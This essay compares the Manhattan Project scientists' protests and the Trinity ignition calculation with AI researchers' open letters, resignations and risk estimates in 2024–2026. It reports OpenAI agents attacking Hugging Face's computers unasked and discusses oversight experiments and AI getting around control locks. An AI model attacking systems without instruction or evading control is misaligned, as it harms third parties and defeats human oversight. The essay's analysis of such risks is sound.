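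Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project after he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb. When he first saw in 1939 that fission might make a bomb, he feared that somebody would build one, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur", as The Independent quotes him. He followed his mentor James Chadwick to Los Alamos in 1944, convinced that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. There he heard General Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This story rests on Rotblat's memory, but Groves told Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

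Chadwick passed on the request, and security officers showed him a thick file that accused Rotblat of spying. According to Digital Commonwealth, which holds an interview with Rotblat, the American authorities nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons. He left in December. His belongings disappeared on the train journey home, according to the blog post *Rotblat* (2009). His departure changed nothing at Los Alamos, and it could hardly have persuaded his colleagues, since he was not allowed to explain it to them. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with him in 1995.

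The next protest came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where scientists had finished most of their work and had time to think about its use. James Franck, a Nobel-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, the committee asked for a demonstration of the bomb before any attack on Japan. It warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control harder to agree. The committee argued mostly from strategy, writing that even if a race was inevitable, America should delay it "to increase our headstart still further" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

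Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the Nuclear Museum. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, attached a note that criticised Franck's committee for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. The Interim Committee, which advised him on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. Compton also sat with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on the Interim Committee's scientific panel, and on 16 June the four reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

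The panel accepted part of Franck's concern. Its *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945, Atomic Archive) advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. But the Interim Committee confirmed its decision on 21 June, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) concludes that neither body seriously considered Franck's ideas on international control.

Szilard then wrote a petition to the president. He later recalled that he no longer expected to stop the bombing, but wanted scientists to put a moral objection on record. In a cover letter to colleagues at other sites, he noted that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and said that scientists on the project would have less excuse for silence (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*). Szilard and 69 others signed the final version of 17 July (Szilard, 1945, *A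 Petition to the President of the United States*). They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities involved.

At Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, many people signed the petition before the military stopped it. Officers said it revealed that a usable weapon existed. Szilard had also asked Edward Teller to circulate it at Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum, Teller told an interviewer decades later that "Oppenheimer talked me out of it" by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to apply that kind of pressure. Teller had reason to shift the blame, because many physicists shunned him after he testified against Oppenheimer in 1954. But in July 1945 he had written to Szilard as if the refusal were his own, saying that no protest would save their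 souls and that using the bomb might convince people that another war would be fatal.

Oppenheimer probably did discourage him, since the argument fits the panel's view that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. But Oppenheimer had himself just advised the government on how to use the bomb, so he evidently accepted that four scientists could advise it in private, though not that dozens should press it together.

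Compton forwarded the petition to the army, and Groves held on to it until 1 August, when Truman was in Germany. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945). When Szilard tried to publish it later in August, the army classified it as secret.

### The staff letters of 2024 and 2026

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. They wanted companies to give up contracts that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff report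 concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public when other routes had failed. OpenAI had conceded part of this a few weeks earlier when, after a public outcry, it dropped a practice under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company.

The Pentagon dispute of early 2026 produced a much larger letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories urged both companies to resist the Pentagon, which was seeking the terms that Anthropic had refused. More than 30 employees of the two companies also supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court brief. The employees did not stop OpenAI from making its own deal, but the company added wording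 against domestic surveillance within days, after criticism from staff and the public.

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. A copy of the list of signatories from that day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*). By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

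The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Oppenheimer had discouraged a petition at Los Alamos in 1945, but Amodei signed this letter alongside his staff. That made it safer to sign, though 267 people still did so anonymously. The letter was also easier to sign because it asked for very little. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down, not to slow down yet. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, commented that the world might never need to use it. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

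None of these three letters cites the atomic scientists as an example. Of the 70 people who added comments in July, three made nuclear comparisons. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom. Alex Zhao of OpenAI, the only one to name the Manhattan Project, cited its decision to go ahead with the Trinity test despite fears that it could ignite the atmosphere. Nobody mentioned Oppenheimer, Szilard or the 1945 petition, the closest precedent for what they were doing. Ullas Gargi of Meta instead cited the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

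AI researchers compare themselves to Oppenheimer in conversation, as Anthropic staff did with Kevin Roose in 2023 and as, according to Christopher Nolan, others did with him. They seldom make the comparison when they ask a government for something. One possible reason is that the atomic scientists' protests failed, whereas governments agreed to protect the ozone layer.

### Jacob Coxon and the calls to slow down

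Several researchers had already voiced public criticism when they left AI companies. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 after long disagreements about its priorities, and Gretchen Krueger followed soon after, according to The American Bazaar. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, Global News reported. None attracted as much attention as Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic.

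Coxon announced his resignation on X in the second week of September 2026. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes his view that staff at OpenAI did not understand the stakes. He thought staff at Anthropic did, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. He asked researchers elsewhere whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", a claim of inevitability that he rejected as an excuse.

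Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of this in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that he and his colleagues really believed AI could kill everyone, and that the company did not yet have a plan to make superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more worried. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos could not have answered him this way, because they did not know what he thought.

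Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had said things similar to Coxon's statements at least four times since 2023, but that the reach of his was new. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about it. This criticism is mostly fair, although he did argue that private companies should not make such decisions alone, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

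None of the passages the press quoted from Coxon mentions the atomic scientists. He wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", and the reporter for Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* replied with the example of a war involving the country with the largest nuclear arsenal. Galloway, the business professor, brought Oppenheimer into the coverage on 18 September.

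*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

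Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where competition law got in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for it, although three months earlier he had named Szilard as the scientist he identified with. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

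The companies were already moving in this direction before Coxon resigned. Altman had spoken in July of a need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for voluntary steps and binding rules just before the resignation. Coxon probably affected the timing of the companies' moves more than their substance. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

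Some people rejected the proposal because they did not believe in the danger. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that President Trump, Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang of Nvidia all dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. China called the plan a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei had invited China's suspicion by promising that a coordinated slowdown would preserve America's lead. The promise was public, so an argument that might reassure Washington was also likely to alarm Beijing. Franck's committee had made a similar appeal to national advantage, but in a secret report that the Soviet Union was not supposed to read.

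Others thought that Amodei had asked for too little. His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). But he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks safety will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by one country cannot provide enough time. If safety does take that long, his conclusion is hard to avoid. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

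The main result by early December was closer outside inspection. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to that of employees. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors. Both companies were still asking for rules that would slow everyone down.

### The cost of dissent in 1945 and 2026

In 1945 secrecy rules limited what scientists could tell the public and one another. The army could stop a petition because the bomb's existence was secret, and a scientist who went to a newspaper risked prosecution. AI companies protect their secrets mainly through contracts, which restrict technical details more effectively than opinions. Coxon could publish his warning without revealing how any model works, and his post had more than 115 million views within about two days. Readers still had to take his word for much of it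 because they had no access to what he had seen.

Leaving is also easier for AI researchers than it was for Rotblat, who needed permission to cross the Atlantic in wartime. They can usually find another well-paid job in the same city. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and signed the July letter while working there. Such moves can strengthen a more careful company, but they do little to slow the industry. Coxon said he was leaving the field, which is closer to what Rotblat did when he gave up weapons work and turned to the medical uses of radiation.

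Unlike the atomic scientists, who earned salaries and had no ownership stake in the bomb, many AI researchers own shares that could make them rich. The shares give them a reason to stay and give critics a reason to suspect their warnings. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Although he still has shares in OpenAI, leaving when he did is good evidence that he was sincere, but no evidence that he was right about the danger. It is better evidence of sincerity than an executive can offer while preparing to sell shares to the public.

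Nobody on the Manhattan Project had legal protection for speaking out. In September 2025 California passed a law that forbids large AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law gives the signers of the 2024 letter part of what they wanted, but it does not protect posts on social media. It would also have done little for Coxon, who objected to the race itself, which is legal, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

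## The risk of igniting the atmosphere and today's estimates of AI catastrophe

In July 2026, Alex Zhao of OpenAI cited the Trinity test to warn that governments afraid of falling behind in AI would tolerate catastrophic risks, Axios reported. Whether Trinity is a good example depends on how likely the physicists thought it was in July 1945 that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Most of them had stopped worrying about it by then.

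### Teller's question

In July 1942 Oppenheimer met a small group of theorists in Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them. They discussed whether the heat of a fission bomb could start fusion in a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which was the original idea for the hydrogen bomb. In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy. Teller asked whether the same heat might start fusion in the air, which is nearly four-fifths nitrogen.

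Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview, the transcript of which appears in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). Oppenheimer thought the reaction "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and Oppenheimer too once he returned. Konopinski later did a much more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

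### The calculation in LA-602

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in an August 1946 report, LA-602. They wrote it a year after Trinity, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly, but it is probably close.

Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so two nitrogen nuclei can fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires extremely hot air. If they fuse, they can form magnesium and a fast helium nucleus. LA-602 puts the energy released at 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times what an atom gives off when it burns. The fast particles then strike other nuclei and heat the air, which could make more nitrogen fuse.

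Radiation works against this by cooling the hot region. At such temperatures electrons have separated from their atoms, and the hot nuclei pass energy to them. The electrons give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is largely transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than radiation carries it away.

The three physicists compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided hard enough, and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV. Later measurements suggest that they overestimated the chance of fusion by at least a factor of two.

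Radiation still removed energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, called the safety factor, was in the thousands at the lower temperatures. It shrank as the air got hotter and reached its lowest value, about 1.6, at roughly 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

The three physicists themselves called the ratio of 1.6 disquieting. Trinity did not come within a factor of 1.6 of ending the world, however, because no bomb could heat the air enough for that ratio to apply. Bethe (1946) estimated in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the air around an atomic bomb reaches about a million degrees, far cooler than the centre of an ordinary star.

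The bomb would also have had to heat a large volume of air at once. The helium nuclei travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a smaller hot region would lose them. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. About one kilogram fissioned at Trinity. In such a large sphere, the electrons would lose extra energy by colliding with light, an effect related to the one for which Compton had won a Nobel Prize.

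LA-602 concludes that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not rule out that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more work on the subject because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support. In October 1945, Teller had told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison.

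Later work largely settled the question. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a runaway fusion reaction under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times their natural deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Where "three in a million" came from

LA-602 gives no probability of disaster. The figure most often attached to the story comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck for The American Weekly, a newspaper magazine. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and calculation then showed it was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, understands the figure as a limit. Nautilus gives the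 same limit, but Horgan gives one in three million, and a 2025 paper co-written by Max Tegmark gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times Horgan's figure.

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, could not see how anyone had calculated such a figure, because nothing in LA-602 would allow it. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through a colleague. Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", and thought it "far, far too large". In the 1970s Bethe had instead said that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent points out that Compton apparently never corrected her, although he had every reason to if she was wrong. There is no known calculation behind the figure. The "near zero" that Oppenheimer gives Groves in Nolan's film is closer to what the physicists thought.

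The figure may still show how much risk Compton would accept. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That was a real alternative in 1942, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

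This gives Zhao's comparison some support, but the Trinity test itself gives it little. Bethe told Horgan that ignition never crossed his mind at the test; he was worried that a part he had helped design might fail. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited when the flash lasted longer than he expected. The scientists were not knowingly gambling with the planet to win a race, because those who understood the calculation did not think the test carried that risk.

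### Tegmark's Compton constant

Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release superintelligence. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (May 2025) reported his proposal that each company calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that people will lose control of such a system. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He hopes that if several companies calculate the figure in an agreed way, the results will create political pressure for safety measures. His own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence.

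Tegmark and three students had introduced the term a few weeks earlier in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025). They had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four simple games, and estimated that the supervisors would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game, when the ability gap was fairly large. In three of the games the supervisors would fail about nine times in ten, which may be where Tegmark's 90% comes from. But the researchers treat the games as a first step and say that only more realistic tests would produce an estimate of the real risk.

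Engels and colleagues also explain that one probability would not be enough, because each new generation of AI brings another chance of losing control. They assume that one failure would be permanent. If the chance is 10% each time, people have a 90% chance of still being in control after one generation, 81% after two and less than 50% after seven. Slowing the arrival of new generations would therefore tend to delay a loss of control, even if nobody lowered the 10%. The ignition problem was simpler in this respect, because the same physics applied to every bomb of a given design.

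Compton is an odd person to name the idea after. Engels and colleagues call the story about him apocryphal, and it does not show a careful estimate guiding a decision. Konopinski's group calculated carefully but did not express the result as a probability. Bethe's 1946 article is a better model for what Tegmark wants, because it laid out the reasoning so that other physicists could check it.

### What AI leaders and researchers estimate

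Several people who lead or helped found the field have given probabilities without a calculation of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10 to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. That would include a collapse of civilisation that some people survive. In 2023 Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, which ranks the danger without giving its probability.

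Other estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, Hendrycks at above 80%, Musk at 10 to 30% and LeCun at below 0.01%. It puts Hinton at 10 to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts him at 50%. Both figures may be accurate, because Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50% but that he usually gave a lower one to take account of people he respected who disagreed.

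Katja Grace, who had earlier studied Szilard's warnings, led one of the largest surveys of AI researchers in 2023, with 2,778 participants. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very large figures. The estimates are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

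These estimates are far above Compton's limit of three in a million. The bottom of Amodei's range, 10 per cent, is about 33,000 times as large. Even LeCun, who thinks the fear is misplaced, gives an upper bound 33 times Compton's limit, although he may well think the true risk is far lower. If Compton meant what Buck reported and applied the same rule to AI, he would have stopped the work based on nearly anyone's estimate.

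### Why the two numbers differ in kind

The ratio of 33,000 is calculated correctly, but it compares an informal limit on the risk of destroying all life in one test with a personal estimate of the risk of a less clearly defined disaster over many years. It is better evidence of how much risk people accept than of how dangerous the two technologies are.

The AI estimates differ more sharply from the ignition calculation itself. Physicists knew which nuclei were in the air, how strongly they repelled one another and how electrons radiate. They did not know exactly how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, but they knew roughly how large that number could be, so they could assume the highest plausible value and see whether the answer changed. Bethe added that collisions near a bomb involved lower energies than physicists normally used in the laboratory, so they did not have to extend the theory beyond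 familiar conditions. As an independent check, he pointed out that the elements common in air and water are also common in stars, which would already have used them up if they reacted easily.

There is no accepted equation for calculating the chance that people lose control of an AI system from its abilities, and no earlier superintelligence to observe. Forecasts of AI catastrophe also depend on what people will do. Companies may slow down, and governments may agree on inspections. Unlike a prediction about how nitrogen behaves, a frightening estimate of AI risk might change the outcome by leading them to act.

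Bethe made a similar distinction in 1946. He thought atomic bombs were "safe by enormous margins" against igniting the air, but saw an "immeasurably greater danger" that nations would fight a war with them. He gave no probability for such a war because none could be calculated from physics. Estimates of AI catastrophe are more like forecasts of nuclear war than like the nitrogen calculation.

A physics calculation allows only for the errors its makers have thought of, and it may omit a reaction. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. But an error of that size would not have ignited the atmosphere at Trinity, where the bomb fell short of the necessary energy by a factor of more than a million.

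### Caution without a calculation

One argument is that the lack of a calculation should make people more careful. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two family members in the back seat. Any sane passenger would refuse. The example works because the benefit is trivial and somebody else is driving. AI could bring much larger benefits, but unlike the passenger, most of the people who would bear its risks have not been asked.

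In March 1946 the Nobel laureate physicist Percy Bridgman warned Bethe that an underwater test at Bikini might ignite the ocean. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought nobody had enough imagination to foresee what happens "when we push far into new territory". He was wrong about the ocean, and a rule that let any such fear stop an experiment would stop nearly all of them. Specialists could show Bridgman why he was wrong. When AI researchers raise a fear about their own systems, their colleagues have so far had no comparable proof to offer.

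Kent calculates how strict a limit on the risk of human extinction would be if it were consistent with British policy on nuclear waste, which does not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. If the acceptable risk falls in proportion to the number of people who might die, the limit for killing all six billion people alive in 2003 is about one in a million billion per year. Kent was writing about particle colliders, for which physicists had strong theoretical arguments that the true risk was zero. He accepts that benefits matter and that such limits might rule out some experiments, though he thinks researchers could often meet them by doing more work first. No one could show that advanced AI meets Kent's limit, so applying it would amount to a ban.

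Sceptics can reply that the AI figures carry too little information to justify anything so drastic. The answers depend heavily on who is asked. Before the Harvard event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience's mean answer to a slightly different version of Grace's question was 50.5%, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend. Agreement among answers can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put Grace's question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. But the models learned from much of the same writing, so their answers are probably closer to a single opinion than to 241 independent ones.

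*The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that nobody has an objective probability but argues that experts' estimates still help governments set priorities. That is reasonable if governments treat the estimates as rough. The difference between 10% and 20% means almost nothing here, and an official could not use either figure to decide whether to allow a particular model. But many of the people who know these systems best put the risk well above zero, and a government can act on that without a precise figure. The sceptics' reply is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but it does not show that the danger is small.

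The figures are more informative about the people who give them than about the risk. An executive who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe and keeps building reveals something about how much risk he will accept, or how little he thinks stopping alone would achieve. Compton, if Buck quoted him correctly, at least had a figure above which he would have stopped. Kent recommends that societies agree on such a limit before a risky experiment, with input from experts who have no stake in it.

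## Where the comparison clarifies and where it misleads

A difference between AI and the atomic bomb undermines only the claims that assume the two are alike in that respect. For example, AI runs on computer chips instead of uranium, which greatly affects how anyone could control it but not whether its makers are responsible.

In the 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, argued that the project succeeded because of conditions that AI lacked. Physicists already understood the science, and the technical problem was narrow. Refugees from Europe had brought many of the world's experts to one country, money was almost unlimited, and everyone feared Hitler.

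Some parts of this list have held up better than others. In 2019, no government AI programme cost nearly as much as the Manhattan Project (about $30 billion in today's money), but companies now spend far more than that on AI every year. Martin and Halina also thought a crash programme was risky while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Nobody understands them yet, but companies have made rapid progress by training larger systems. The one similarity they accepted, that technical experts often have little say in how others use their work, has held up better.

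### Purpose, materials and ownership

LeCun's objection about purpose is correct but incomplete. An atomic bomb is "purely a device of death", as the blog Windows on Theory puts it, and a language model is not. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article for the Bulletin, argues that the line between peaceful and military work is also clearer for nuclear technology. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so inspectors can look for those materials. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate mode for each use.

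The nuclear line was never as sharp as this suggests. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have involved disagreements about where the line is. Governments settled it through negotiation, and they could try to do the same for AI, though they could rely less on physics.

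The difference in purpose matters mostly for how responsible the makers are. Los Alamos existed to make a weapon, whereas people who train a general model expect most of its uses to be good. In that respect they are closer to Hahn and Meitner, whose work revealed fission, than to Oppenheimer. This is only a partial excuse, because a company knows that some customers will misuse its model and can test for dangerous abilities before selling it. The difference does little to reduce the stakes, because a useful technology can do as much damage as a weapon and governments will find it harder to give up.

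AI resembles the bomb most closely in its need for scarce materials. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens advanced chips to uranium, and Klyman and Piliero, who reject most of the nuclear comparison, accept this part. They estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. One of the studies in Hatz's review notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The American and British attempt to buy up uranium did not work for long, however. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that the two countries held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but there was too much low-grade ore elsewhere for them to keep the bomb from others indefinitely.

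The likeness ends once a company has trained a model, because anyone who copies its weights, the large file of numbers that training produces, has the model. In the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union stole a bomb design but still had to build reactors and factories to use it. Someone who steals weights can skip most of that work, though running the model on a large scale still takes many chips. Some companies also publish their weights, and Klyman and Piliero warn that users can cheaply retrain such a model to remove its safeguards.

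The accuracy of claims about inevitability and control depends on the stage of development. Few organisations have enough chips to train the most capable models, so governments could slow that work, and calling the next model inevitable is an exaggeration. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back. Nolan's remark that nobody can take knowledge back fits a published model better than it fits the bomb.

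Private companies helped build the bomb, but they were contractors to a government that owned the result. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies worldwide in 2023 and two built by governments. Private ownership gives an AI executive more responsibility than Oppenheimer had, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms showed.

Private ownership makes AI harder for governments to control in some ways and easier in others. Truman could have ended the Manhattan Project with an order, but no official has that power over competing companies in several countries. Yet governments routinely regulate companies, often more willingly than they restrain their own armed forces. Klyman and Piliero cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise companies without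 owning them.

### Proof of harm, timing and agency

Before August 1945 the physicists had only forecasts, but some were remarkably good. In July 1941 the British scientists of the MAUD committee predicted that a bomb with 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of about 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times as much uranium and released the equivalent of about 13,000 tons, according to Ord, so the prediction was close per kilogram. The committee's cost estimate for a uranium plant was much worse, at less than a fortieth of what the Americans eventually spent.

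Physicists had a fair idea of what a bomb would do long before they knew whether anyone could afford one. AI companies, by contrast, can predict the cost of training their next model much better than its effects. This weakens the claim that AI's makers foresaw the danger. They may have warned about it for years, but they could not calculate it as the MAUD committee did for the bomb, or as Konopinski and his colleagues did for the ignition of the atmosphere.

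Critics of the comparison often point out that AI has had no Hiroshima. This makes claims about the stakes harder to prove, but the bombings did less to limit nuclear weapons than people tend to assume. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the weapons from spreading. Governments took more than a decade to create the first international atomic authority, and several leading figures of the period doubted that anyone could prevent the spread. The bombing also removed any doubt that an atomic bomb would work, and Ord notes that the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards. An AI disaster might frighten governments into an agreement, or it might make them want the same capability for themselves.

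The two technologies also reached the public differently. Most people outside the Manhattan Project first heard of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima, whereas companies release AI to the public continually. As Martin and Halina observe, everyone involved in the project knew after Trinity that it had succeeded. AI researchers, however, do not agree on what would count as success in building AGI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI is less like a nuclear war than a nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that could follow one, with uncertain effects that cascade from one system to another instead of a single blow.

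Gradual release undermines the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" more than it undermines any of the five claims. There may be no single moment when developers have to face the consequences, only many smaller decisions that each seem manageable. But the bomb seems more sudden than AI partly because it was developed in secret, and scientists inside the project had years to reconsider. AI could also become more like the bomb in this respect if AI systems take over most AI research, because a company's internal models may then improve much faster than outsiders could tell from its public ones.

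Finally, a bomb differs in having no goals of its own. Oppenheimer and his colleagues worried about what politicians would do with it, but they never had to worry that it would resist them. AI agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face's computers.

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without authority from arming a nuclear weapon. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because both sides were safer if nobody could fire a missile without permission. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, has said that the United States and its competitors need something similar for AI. But a sufficiently capable AI system might find its own way around the lock, a problem that weapons designers never faced because a lock on a bomb only has to stop people.

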